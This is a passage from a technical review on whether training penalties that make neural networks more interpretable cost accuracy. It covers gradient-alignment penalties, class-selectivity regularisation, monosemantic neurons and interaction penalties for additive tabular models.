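$$L(\theta, x, y) - \lambda_d \cos\big(J(x), I(x)\big) + \lambda_m \|J(x)\|$$

The second term rewards a gradient that points in the same direction as the target, and the third keeps the gradient small. The targets came from an adversarially trained network. To remove noise, the researchers averaged its gradients over 50 slightly altered copies of each image (a technique called SmoothGrad) and set small values to zero.

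The table gives results on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with $\ell_\infty$ attacks. As a control, Noack and colleagues shuffled the pixels of the target maps, which destroyed the maps' meaning.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust at 4/255 | Robust at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.00 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Penalty on the gradients of all class scores | 85.41 | 32.27 | 2.51 |
| Shuffled target maps | 85.70 | 29.19 | 1.87 |
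| Target maps from an ordinary network | 84.39 | 28.00 | 1.84 |
| Target maps from a robust network | 85.69 | 46.64 | 14.25 |
| Adversarial training ($\ell_2$, 80/255) | 90.34 | 59.43 | 25.37 |

Robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255 was 17 percentage points higher with meaningful maps than with shuffled ones, and clean accuracy was the same. The direction of the gradient therefore matters as well as its size. On MNIST, the method lowered clean accuracy from 99.5 to 98.2 per cent and raised robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 from 9 to 67 per cent.

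The targets came from a robust network, so the new network may have partly copied that network's robustness. Noack and colleagues reply that SmoothGrad maps worked better as targets than raw gradients from the same robust network (46.6 against 39.9 per cent at 4/255). They do not propose the method as a practical defence. It would also be a poor way to make a network interpretable, since the network that supplied the maps was more accurate and more robust than the one trained on them.

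Later work supports the link between clear gradients and robustness. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers directly to have gradients that match human perception, and found that closer matches made the classifiers more robust. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues obtained substantial robustness on ImageNet just by training gradients to concentrate on the edges in each image.

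### Why a very strong penalty makes a network useless

A network that ignores its input has an input gradient of zero, so it pays no penalty however large $\lambda$ is. With ten equally common classes, its best option is to give each class a probability of 0.1, for a loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. The best network at any $\lambda$ must do at least as well in total. If $R$ is the average squared gradient, this means

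$$L + \lambda R \le \ln 10, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R \le \frac{\ln 10}{\lambda}$$

At $\lambda = 1{,}000$ the average squared gradient can be at most 0.0023, and as $\lambda$ grows it must approach zero. If every output has zero gradient throughout a connected region of inputs, the network produces the same output everywhere in that region.

Such a network must output the same probabilities $p_k$ for every image. If a fraction $f_k$ of the images belongs to class $k$, the network's average loss is $-\sum_k f_k \ln p_k$, which is lowest when $p_k = f_k$. The network therefore predicts the class frequencies. With ten balanced classes, it is right 10 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

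By some measures this network looks ideal, because no attack can change its answer, its gradient map is blank, and what it computes is easy to describe. Ross and Doshi-Velez saw signs of this in their most strongly penalised networks, which were equally accurate on normal and attacked images.

The argument has a gap, because the penalty applies only at the training images. A very flexible network could keep its answers constant around each image and change them only in the spaces between classes. Its penalty would then be zero, and it would lose no training accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that the classes in common image datasets lie far enough apart for this to be possible in principle. In practice, a strong penalty can prevent training from finding this solution, as with the ReLU network on ImageNet.

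### Why a weak penalty can be cheap

A regression with one weight shows how the price changes with $\lambda$. Let the input $x$ have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, let the correct answer be $y = x$, and let the model predict $wx$. The gradient of the prediction with respect to the input is $w$. (Penalising the gradient of the prediction instead of the loss keeps the example simple.) Training then minimises

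$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x - wx)^2\big] + \lambda w^2 = (1-w)^2 + \lambda w^2$$

The derivative is zero at $w = 1/(1+\lambda)$.

| $\lambda$ | Fitted weight | Fall in squared weight | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 17% | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 75% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 99% | 0.83 |

A model that always predicts zero has an excess loss of 1. The weakest penalty removes a sixth of the squared gradient, with an excess loss less than a hundredth of that. The strongest penalty removes nearly all of the gradient, but leaves a model that is little better than always predicting zero.

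The same pattern appears near the minimum of any smooth loss. Suppose the loss has curvature $h$ at its minimum, and the penalty has slope $g$ there. Moving the weight by $d$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}hd^2$ and changes the penalty by about $gd$. The best move is $d = -\lambda g/h$, which gives

$$\text{rise in loss} \approx \frac{\lambda^2 g^2}{2h}, \qquad \text{fall in penalty} \approx \frac{\lambda g^2}{h}$$

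Reducing the penalty by one unit therefore raises the loss by about $\lambda/2$, which is almost nothing when $\lambda$ is small. In the example, $h$ and $g$ are both 2, so at $\lambda = 0.1$ the formulas predict that the loss rises by 0.01 and the penalty falls by 0.2, close to the true values of 0.008 and 0.17. At $\lambda = 1$ they predict 1 and 2, but the true values are 0.25 and 0.75, so the approximation no longer holds.

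The penalty can reduce some gradients without raising the training loss. Suppose the model has a second input that is always zero in the training data, and its weight starts at 1. Changing this weight doesn't affect the training loss, so any positive $\lambda$ will eventually shrink it to zero. The gradient map then stops highlighting this irrelevant input.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, propose a similar account for images. A gradient penalty applies equally to sensitivity in all directions, but the task loss rises if the network becomes less sensitive to the parts of an image that identify its class, so the network loses sensitivity mainly in other directions. The paper distinguishes weak robustness, an intermediate regime in which the network behaves like an ideal classifier, and excessive robustness. If interpretability is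 measured by gradient maps, the intermediate regime would be the target when setting the strength of this penalty.

Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, give an example where the task loss does not determine the explanation. Their model uses a neural network to produce a separate set of coefficients for each row of a table, then predicts with a weighted sum that people can read. Suppose the true coefficients are 1 and 3 and the inputs are 2 and 4, so the correct answer is 14. Coefficients of 0 and 3.5 give the same answer but wrongly imply that the first input has no effect. An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the coefficients, favours the wrong pair because its total is 3.5, compared with 4 for the true pair.

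Hammer and colleagues added a penalty for coefficients that fail to predict the model's own output at nearby points. On artificial data with true effects of 0.667 and 0.905, the original model's coefficients were −0.005 and 0.009, while the penalised model's were 0.656 and 0.913. Test error rose only from 0.0115 to 0.0118. On real datasets, the penalty improved predictions.

The argument that weak penalties barely increase the task loss assumes that the penalty is smooth. If the penalty in the one-weight model were instead a fixed $\lambda$ for any nonzero weight, nothing would change until $\lambda$ reached 1, when the weight would drop from 1 to 0 and the whole benefit of the model would disappear. The argument also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the task loss. If training stops early, the loss still has a slope, so a small change to the weights can change the loss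 by an amount proportional to the size of that change.

Even when both assumptions hold, the result applies only to training loss. Test error can fall if the penalty prevents overfitting, or rise faster than training loss if the penalty removes something the network needs to predict well on new data.

### A sweep of penalties on surrogate networks

*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Tsay, 2026) compared several penalties at the same three values of $\lambda$. The aim was faster optimisation, not interpretability. A surrogate network imitates a complicated function so that optimisation software can search for its minimum. The software must consider both states of every ReLU neuron that could be on or off, so the search becomes very slow when there are many such neurons.

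Tsay tried ordinary L1 and L2 penalties, which add up the absolute values and the squares of all the weights, respectively. Tsay also tried penalties designed for this problem, including one that reduces the range of values each neuron can receive and another that pushes neurons towards being always on or always off. The table gives the test error of the deepest networks as a multiple of the error without a penalty, averaged over three test functions.

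| Penalty | $\lambda = 0.0001$ | $\lambda = 0.001$ | $\lambda = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 33 | 352 | 1,493 |
| L2 | 12 | 97 | 761 |
| Range of each neuron | 0.78 | 1.75 | 11.0 |
| Distance from always on or off | 0.80 | 1.34 | 6.5 |

At the lowest strength, the specialised penalties slightly reduced the error. They also shortened the search by up to four orders of magnitude, whereas the search on the deepest networks without a penalty exceeded the 30-minute time limit. The L1 and L2 penalties increased the error even at the lowest strength, which seems to contradict the idea that weak penalties do little harm to accuracy.

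However, $\lambda = 0.0001$ was effectively stronger for the L1 and L2 penalties than for the specialised ones, because Tsay summed the L1 and L2 penalties over all the weights but averaged the specialised ones over neurons. The deepest networks have more than 2,000 weights, so a strength of 0.0001 on the sum equals more than 0.2 on the average. Depth probably makes this worse, because the effects multiply from layer to layer. At the lowest strength, the L1 penalty raised the error 4.5-fold in the shallowest networks and 33-fold in the deepest.

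The ratios also make small absolute changes look large when the original error is tiny. If the one-weight model had an unavoidable error of 0.0001, a $\lambda$ of 0.1 would raise its total error 84-fold, an increase of only 0.008. Tsay gives only ratios, and they varied widely between test functions, so the absolute increase in error is unclear.

Tsay did not test whether the networks became easier for people to understand. A neuron that is always on or off simplifies the network's formula, so the specialised penalties might help in that way. But a formula that a computer can search quickly may still have thousands of terms, too many for a person to follow.

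## Making individual neurons respond to single classes

Gradient maps describe how a whole network reacts to one image. Researchers also study individual neurons, which are easiest to interpret when each responds to a single recognisable thing. They call such neurons monosemantic, and neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. Leavitt and Morcos tested how accuracy changes when training makes neurons more or less selective for single classes.

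### One setting for both directions

The class selectivity index compares a neuron's average activation for its top class with its average for all the others. Suppose a neuron in a CIFAR-10 classifier has an average activation of 2.0 for cats, 1.4 for dogs and 0.2 for each of the other eight classes. Its average for the nine classes other than cats is 3.0/9, or 0.33, so

$$SI = \frac{2.0 - 0.33}{2.0 + 0.33} \approx 0.71$$

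The index is differentiable, so Leavitt and Morcos could add it to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual cross-entropy, and $\mu_{SI}$ is the index averaged over the neurons in each layer and then over the layers. The average excludes the output layer, whose neurons have to be class-selective.

A positive $\alpha$ rewards selectivity and a negative one penalises it. With $\alpha = 1$, raising the average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.45 lowers the total loss as long as cross-entropy rises by less than 0.1.

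Leavitt and Morcos trained ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. They trained ResNet-20 and a version of VGG16, an older design, on CIFAR-10. They used 20 copies of each network at each strength, enough to detect small differences.

### Less selectivity

The table gives the average selectivity of each network with ordinary training and after a penalty, with the change in accuracy in percentage points.

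| Network | Ordinary selectivity | Reduced selectivity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet-20 | 0.22 | 0.09 (2.5-fold cut) | none |
| ResNet-20 | 0.22 | 0.01 (20-fold cut) | about −2 |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 0.07 (5-fold cut) | −0.5 |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 0.03 (10-fold cut) | about −1 |

ResNet-18 did best at $\alpha = -1$, where its accuracy rose from 51.57 to 53.60 per cent. The gain had disappeared by $\alpha = -3$, and penalties stronger than −3.5 reduced accuracy increasingly. Most of the benefit came from penalising selectivity in the early layers. When Leavitt and Morcos penalised it only in the last three layers, ResNet-18 gained less than half a percentage point and ResNet-20 lost accuracy.

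The term can also slow training. An ordinary ResNet-18 took about 35 passes through the data to reach 95 per cent of its best accuracy, while networks with $\alpha$ between −2 and 1 took up to 51.

### More selectivity

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy significantly in all three networks, even at the smallest strength tested, which was 0.1 for VGG16. At $\alpha = 2$, ResNet-18 was about 6 points less accurate than at $\alpha = -2$, which puts it roughly 4 to 6 points below the ordinary network. At $\alpha = 5$, its accuracy was about 25 per cent, half the normal figure. ResNet-20 lost accuracy at lower strengths, and was down 5 points by $\alpha = 0.7$.

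Leavitt and Morcos considered two simpler explanations for these losses. The first was reduced capacity, because strong rewards for selectivity left many neurons in ResNet-20 dead, meaning that they never activated. Replacing ReLU with a version that has a nonzero slope for negative inputs eliminated the dead neurons, but accuracy still collapsed. The second was that neurons became selective by activating for very few images, but at $\alpha = 0.7$ most neurons in ResNet-20 still responded to more than 80 per cent of images.

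Leavitt and Morcos describe trained networks as perched at the edge of a performance cliff. The image fits the direction of the effect better than its steepness, since ResNet-18 lost only a few points of accuracy before the collapse at large $\alpha$. The argument that weak penalties do little harm applies to training loss, so it doesn't rule out an immediate drop in test accuracy. ResNet-18's test accuracy was not at its peak under ordinary training, so it could rise when the penalty pushed selectivity one way and fall when it pushed the other.

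### Selectivity spread across several neurons

A network could satisfy the penalty by spreading its selectivity across combinations of neurons. Suppose one neuron has an average activation of 3 for cats and 2 for dogs, and another has 2 for cats and 3 for dogs. With only these two classes, each neuron has a selectivity of 0.2. Subtracting the second neuron from the first gives 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Adding 1 to make both values non-negative gives 2 and 0, a selectivity of 1. The class information is therefore still easy to extract from the two neurons together, even though neither shows it clearly on its own.

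Leavitt and Morcos tested in two ways whether the penalty had merely rotated the selectivity away from single neurons. In one, they compared networks using canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method that is unaffected by rotations and other reversible linear changes to the activations. If the penalty had only caused a rotation, a penalised network should resemble an ordinary one as closely as it resembles another penalised one. Penalised networks resembled ordinary ones less than they resembled each other, except at the weakest penalty in ResNet-18.

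They also searched each layer for the rotation of its activations that gave the highest selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had reduced selectivity in combinations of neurons too. But the maximum hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, perhaps because they are so close to the output.

### What the index misses

A neuron can have a clear meaning but a low selectivity index. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 for every animal and 0 for every vehicle. Its average activation for the nine classes other than its top one is 5/9, so its index is only 0.29. A neuron with an activation of 1 for cats and 5/9 for everything else has the same index, although a person would find the animal detector much easier to explain.

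Rewarding class selectivity discourages neurons that detect features shared by many classes, such as fur, wheels or edges. The loss of accuracy may come from removing these shared features rather than from making neurons easier to understand. *Selectivity considered harmful* does not test whether people find the more selective neurons clearer.

A high index can also be misleading. Leavitt and Morcos checked their results with a measure called precision, which is the share of a neuron's most activating images that belong to the most common class among them. In their example, a neuron that responds only to ten cat pictures has a selectivity of 1, but its precision over 1,000 images is 0.11, close to the minimum of 0.1. In ResNet-20, the two measures agreed less well when the reward for selectivity was large.

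A network may need selectivity to learn well even if it can do without it once trained, which qualifies the claim that networks don't need selectivity. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked a ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in the first pass through the data, then fell over the next few passes in the early and middle layers. Suppressing it from the start made the final network significantly worse, but suppressing it from the fifth pass made no substantial difference. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that class-selective neurons provide a crude early solution while the network still behaves almost linearly.

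### Robustness to corruption, attacks and wrong labels

A follow-up paper, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), tested the networks on altered images. Reducing selectivity made them more robust to ordinary corruptions such as noise and blur, and raised ResNet-18's average accuracy on corrupted Tiny ImageNet images from 13.5 to 17 per cent. Increasing selectivity made them more robust to adversarial attacks. Adversarial training also made neurons more class-selective, and stronger attacks during training increased selectivity further. Adversarially trained networks are therefore more interpretable by this measure too, but less accurate on clean images.

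In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that monosemantic features challenge the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They trained ResNet-18 networks without labels, froze them, and trained a linear classifier on their output. They compared ordinary features with two more monosemantic kinds. One came from a sparse autoencoder, and the other from training that allowed only non-negative features, which makes most of them zero for any given image. To test robustness, they replaced some training labels with random wrong ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent on ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet.

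| Wrong training labels | Ordinary features | Sparse autoencoder | Non-negative training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 | 66.2 | 66.7 |
| 10% | 63.1 | 65.3 | 65.4 |
| 50% | 56.4 | 59.7 | 62.3 |
| 90% | 34.4 | 45.9 | 48.1 |

The monosemantic features had a large advantage when most labels were wrong, but none when all were right. On CIFAR-100 with correct labels, non-negative training lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Zhang and colleagues also adapted pretrained networks to ImageNet-100 using a tenth of the labelled images. Keeping the features monosemantic lowered training accuracy but raised accuracy on new images by 3.9 points, which suggests less overfitting. Both methods also make features sparser, so the experiments don't establish that monosemanticity caused the gains.

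Zhang and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation based on a toy model with two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and room for only one number. The label depends on which feature is larger. A polysemantic neuron stores $x_1 - x_2$, while a monosemantic one stores only $x_1$. The polysemantic neuron separates the classes better when the labels are correct, but Zhang and colleagues prove that the monosemantic one does better once at least a quarter of the labels are wrong. They measure separation as

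$$J = \frac{|\mu_0 - \mu_1|}{\sigma_0\,\sigma_1}$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the neuron's average values for the two classes and $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are the standard deviations. Doubling all of a neuron's activations halves $J$, although the classes are just as easy to tell apart. The point at which the monosemantic neuron overtakes the other therefore depends partly on the scale of the activations, which makes the proof weaker support than the experiments.

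These gains don't overturn the result of *Selectivity considered harmful*, which concerned clean data and correct labels. However, Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the loss of accuracy depends on the constraint. Non-negative training on ImageNet-100 lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, without dictating which features the network represents.

### Training against monosemantic neurons

Some researchers argue that monosemantic neurons hold networks back. Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, started from evidence that such neurons are rarer in larger language models, and proposed that reducing them would improve smaller ones. To find them during training without labelled features, they scored each activation $z$ by its distance from the neuron's average $\bar z$, relative to the neuron's variance $S^2$:

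$$\phi = \frac{(z - \bar z)^2}{S^2}$$

A neuron whose activation is usually near 1, with a variance of 4, scores 9 when its activation jumps to 7. A high score means the activation is unusual, which is consistent with the neuron responding to one rare feature but does not prove that it has a single meaning.

Wang and colleagues' method replaces high-scoring activations with the neuron's average during training, so that later layers have to use other neurons. Replacement alone can have the wrong effect, because the weight update that would restore the missing activation pushes the neuron's real output further from its average. They therefore reversed the sign of the gradient, so that the update moves the output back toward the average.

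The average score of the language model BERT on a set of language tasks rose from 79.6 to 80.2, or to 80.5 with tuning. Accuracy rose by at most 0.3 points for three sizes of image classifier. On the medium-sized one, the simple replacements raised accuracy by 0.2 points, as much as the untuned full method. But Wang and colleagues found that simple replacement made neurons in the largest classifier slightly more monosemantic. Some of the benefit may therefore come from disrupting training in a useful way, as dropout does, rather than from removing monosemantic neurons.

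The same group applied the idea to pretraining in *Learning Towards Emergence* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2025). They trained Pythia language models with 70 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion weights, and penalised the highest-scoring 2 per cent of neurons in two middle layers. When the prompt contained no worked examples, average accuracy on three question sets rose by about one percentage point at every size. Dropout produced the same average gain in the 410-million-weight model but not in the other two.

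These gains are small and come from training runs a tenth of the usual length. Most questions in ARC-Challenge, one of the question sets, have four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. Every model scored below that, so differences between them there mean little. The experiments give no good reason to think that monosemantic neurons seriously limit a language model.

However, the review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cites *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) as finding a positive correlation between monosemanticity and model capacity, and calls the question unsettled. It also describes toy models in which adding neurons to each layer reduced polysemanticity but required more computation.

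### Clearer units without more selective neurons

The usefulness of specialised neurons may depend on the data. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) studies simple networks on artificial data with 50 clusters, each with its own predictive directions, and describes neurons that specialise in single clusters as a form of feature learning. Such neurons have an obvious use in this data, but their use is less obvious for photographs of different animals, which share many features.

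Other work from 2026 tries to make networks clearer without making their original neurons more selective. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) adds a loss term that places neurons with related functions close together. The term lowered accuracy by 1.6 points and concentrated the neurons responsible for a prediction into clusters, but left the class selectivity of individual neurons unchanged. An evaluation that measured only accuracy and selectivity would therefore miss the benefit of this clustering.

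*DUNE* (2026) instead splits each polysemantic neuron into several subunits with distinct meanings. The subunits reproduce the original network's output almost exactly, so accuracy stays the same, while earlier methods in the same comparison lost up to 7 points. This does not contradict Leavitt and Morcos's finding about training, because the network still computes the same thing. People can therefore obtain more monosemantic units without forcing the network to learn them, though they have more units to examine.

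## Limiting interactions between inputs in tabular models

In a table of data, each column usually has a meaning of its own, such as a patient's age or the number of rooms in a house. People can read a model of such data without looking at its neurons, provided that no column changes the effect of another. An additive model guarantees this by giving each input $x_i$ its own curve $f_i$ and adding up the results:

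$$f(x) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$$

The curves can have any shape, and $d$ plots show the whole model. To check a prediction, a person reads one height from each plot and adds them. Caruana and colleagues used such a model on pneumonia patients and found that asthma appeared to lower the risk of death. The pattern arose from how hospitals triaged these patients, and an ordinary network could have relied on it without anyone noticing.

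### What an additive model cannot represent

Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Suppose house values, in thousands of dollars, depend on two things:

| | Far from a city | Near a city |
|---|---|---|
| Inland | 100 | 200 |
| Coastal | 200 | 500 |

Being near a city adds 100 to a house's value inland and 300 on the coast, but an additive model has to add the same amount in both places. If the four kinds of house are equally common, its best predictions are 50, 250, 250 and 450, each wrong by 50. The size of the interaction is 500 − 200 − 200 + 100 = 200, and the error is a quarter of that. For some interactions, an additive model can do no better than predict the average. If the four values were 0, 1, 1 and 0, it would predict 0.5 for every house.

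### A penalty on interactions

Neural additive models build the constraint into the architecture, with a separate small network for each input. Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, instead trains an ordinary network and penalises its interactions. The method takes two rows of the table, $x$ and $\tilde x$, swaps their values in column $i$, and combines the network's four outputs as in the house example:

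$$Q_i(x, \tilde x) = f(x) - f(x^{(i)}) - f(\tilde x^{(i)}) + f(\tilde x)$$

Here $x^{(i)}$ is $x$ with its value in column $i$ taken from $\tilde x$, and $\tilde x^{(i)}$ is the reverse. In an additive model every term cancels, so $Q_i$ is zero. Conversely, if $Q_i$ is zero for every column and every possible pair of rows, the model must be additive. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big] + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \mathbb{E}\big[Q_i(x,\tilde x)^2\big]$$

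where $S$ is a set of four columns drawn at random at each step. The penalty roughly triples the cost of training. A second derivative might seem a simpler way to detect interactions, but in a ReLU network it is zero almost everywhere, because the network is made of flat pieces and its interactions lie in the creases between them.

Di Cecco tested a range of penalty strengths on networks with one hidden layer, trained to predict median house value from eight inputs. The dataset was California Housing, which covers 20,433 districts. The table gives the average squared $Q_i$ and the mean squared error on test data, in units of $100,000 squared. The last column is the square root of that error in dollars.

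| $\lambda$ | Remaining interaction | Share removed | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.855 | – | 0.370 | $60,800 |
| 0.1 | 0.073 | 91% | 0.378 | $61,500 |
| 1 | 0.012 | 98.6% | 0.399 | $63,200 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 99.9% | 0.423 | $65,000 |
| 300 | 0.0001 | 99.99% | 0.470 | $68,600 |

The error rises by 0.100 over the whole range. Removing the first 91 per cent of the interaction accounts for only 0.008 of this, while the final tenfold reduction in interaction, from $\lambda = 10$ to 300, accounts for 0.047. Di Cecco concludes that the network needs only a small part of the interactions it learns. The first step raised the error by even less than the approximation for weak penalties predicts. At $\lambda = 0.1$, that approximation gives a rise in loss of about $\lambda/2$ per unit of penalty removed, or 0.039 in total. Some of the interactions may have been fitting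 noise in the training data.

Part of the late rise in error may not be due to additivity. Di Cecco puts the error of additive networks of this width at about 0.44, so a network with an error of 0.470 is probably over-regularised. If an additive network's error is 0.44, additivity adds about 0.07 to the error, and three quarters of that increase is already present at $\lambda = 10$.

How much accuracy an additive model loses also depends on how it fits the curve for each input. With two hidden layers, the ordinary network had an error of 0.282 and the best exactly additive network had an error of 0.376. Boosted stumps, which add up many decision trees that each split one input once, are also exactly additive, but their error was only 0.338. House values change abruptly at some boundaries, and stumps produce steps more easily than a smooth network does. However, Di Cecco did not test boosted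 trees that can combine inputs, which would be the matched baseline for the stumps.

A low interaction score does not guarantee that every plot is reliable. People often plot one input's effect in an ordinary network by holding the other inputs at their averages, but if the inputs interact, the curve depends on the values chosen. In the California networks, the curves for income and house age barely changed with $\lambda$, but those for latitude and longitude kept changing until $\lambda$ reached about 10. A weak penalty is therefore enough for a user interested in income, but reading the effect of location requires a penalty strong enough to cause most of the loss of accuracy.

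Choosing $\lambda$ by accuracy alone undermines the aim of limiting interactions. When Di Cecco used a search procedure to do this on California Housing, it selected a value of about 0.06, and the model lost much of its additivity. He recommends deciding how much interaction is acceptable before choosing $\lambda$.

### When fewer interactions improve accuracy

Di Cecco repeated the comparison on five smaller datasets. The table gives mean squared errors for networks with two hidden layers and for the best of four exactly additive models. Errors can't be compared between datasets.

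| Dataset | Rows | Ordinary network | Penalised, $\lambda = 1$ | Best exactly additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 20,433 | 0.282 | 0.328 | 0.338 |
| Abalone | 4,177 | 4.74 | 4.40 | 4.41 |
| Red wine | 1,599 | 0.534 | 0.448 | 0.412 |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 64.2 | 70.4 | 32.3 |
| Bike rentals | 728 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.399 |
| Boston Housing | 506 | 9.90 | 10.65 | 12.13 |

An additive model had the lowest error, or nearly the lowest, on three datasets, though on abalone the advantage is well within the variation between training runs. Picking the best of four models by test error also biases the comparison in favour of the additive models. On concrete, boosted stumps halved the error but the penalised network did worse than the ordinary one, so a good deal of the gain comes from the stumps' step-shaped functions. The ordinary network did best on the two smallest datasets, so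 a shortage of data isn't enough by itself to give additive models an advantage.

The wine data are the clearest example of a penalty improving both accuracy and interpretability. In a separate test with ten runs, $\lambda = 3$ lowered the error from 0.480 to 0.454 and reduced the interaction between inputs to about a tenth. Every run improved at every strength tested between 0.3 and 3.

The penalised network also beat the ordinary one on three medical datasets with 303 to 768 patients. For heart disease, its AUC rose from 0.895 to 0.924. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it.) On one of the three datasets, the boosted stumps had a higher error than the ordinary network (0.332 against 0.320), although Di Cecco claims that every additive method beat the ordinary network on all three.

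*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) divides a model's error into two parts to explain how a constraint can help. Approximation error is the error of the best model that the constraint allows. Estimation error is the extra error from finding that model with limited data. A constraint can never reduce approximation error, because it only removes candidate models, but it can reduce estimation error.

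Suppose a doctor wants to predict a score from six yes-or-no questions, and the score has random noise with a variance of 1. An unrestricted model estimates an average for each of the 64 combinations of answers, while an additive model estimates only seven numbers. If the patients are spread evenly over the combinations, each model's estimation error is the number of estimates divided by the number of patients. Suppose also that the additive model misses interactions that add 0.1 to its error.

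| Patients | Additive model | Unrestricted model |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.1 + 0.035 = 0.135 | 0.32 |
| 570 | 0.1 + 0.012 = 0.112 | 0.112 |
| 20,000 | 0.1 + 0.0004 = 0.1004 | 0.003 |

The additive model outperforms the ordinary network only with fewer than 570 patients. If the interactions were stronger, the ordinary network would overtake it with fewer patients, which may be why the ordinary network could do better on datasets as small as Boston Housing. Other remedies for overfitting also reduce estimation error, so a more carefully regularised network might remove some of the additive models' advantage.

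### Curves too wild to read

An additive model is interpretable only if people can make sense of its curves. When the data contain real interactions, a model that cannot represent them directly can reduce its error by bending its curves. Di Cecco warns that exact additivity can therefore produce jagged curves that are harder to read than those of a smoother model with a few interactions left. Neural additive models were even introduced with a special activation function designed to let their curves jump.

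Kolmogorov proved in 1957 that any continuous function of several inputs can be built from functions of one input and addition. A simple example uses two digits, $a$ and $b$. The sum $10a + b$ identifies both, so a single curve applied to that sum can reproduce any table of 100 values, although the curve may have to jump at every step. A model built from one-input functions is therefore not necessarily easy to understand. Ordinary additive models don't apply another curve to the sum, which makes them much less expressive but leaves less room for hidden complexity.

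The warning is plausible, but Di Cecco did not measure how rough the curves were or ask people to read them. On California Housing, four different additive methods produced similar curves wherever data were plentiful, which suggests the curves were not arbitrary. A better-documented problem is that the combined effect of correlated inputs can be divided between their curves in many ways. The average numbers of rooms and bedrooms have a correlation above 0.8, so raising one curve and lowering the other can leave the predictions almost unchanged.

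### Whether the trade-off is a myth

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her strongest claim is that, on structured data with meaningful inputs, deep networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules after suitable preprocessing.

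One of her examples is predicting whether a defendant in Florida will be rearrested within two years. A list of three rules, using only age, sex and number of past offences, was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors. Another is a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, which asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. An additive model performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

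Rudin's general argument relies on the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best. Many quite different models often fit limited data about equally well, so this set can be large, and a large, varied set probably contains a simple model. Conversely, *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) states that a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability arises when none of the accurate models is interpretable.

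The argument gives reason to expect a simple, accurate model in some settings but does not guarantee one. On California Housing, the best exactly additive model had a fifth more error than the ordinary network. COMPAS is also a weak comparison, since Rudin herself says that it is secret rather than complicated and would be interpretable if its owner published it. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites Hand's finding that simple models often achieve more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones, which leaves a gap that could matter in medicine. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box had an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900, so the additive model ranked 10 per cent of pairs wrongly, compared with 8.3 per cent for the black box.

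The unconstrained models have also improved since Rudin wrote. Tuned neural networks and boosted trees led the original leaderboard of *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 tabular datasets. In *Seldon TFM family* (2026), the developers' own model ranks fourth on that benchmark. Its Elo rating is 904 points above that of boosted trees with default settings, which implies that it wins about 99 per cent of comparisons with them. But Elo ratings are based on how often a model wins, not by how much, so the differences in performance could be trivial.

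Rudin also objects that fixed benchmarks cannot measure the benefit of using interpretability to find and correct errors in the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results exposed errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

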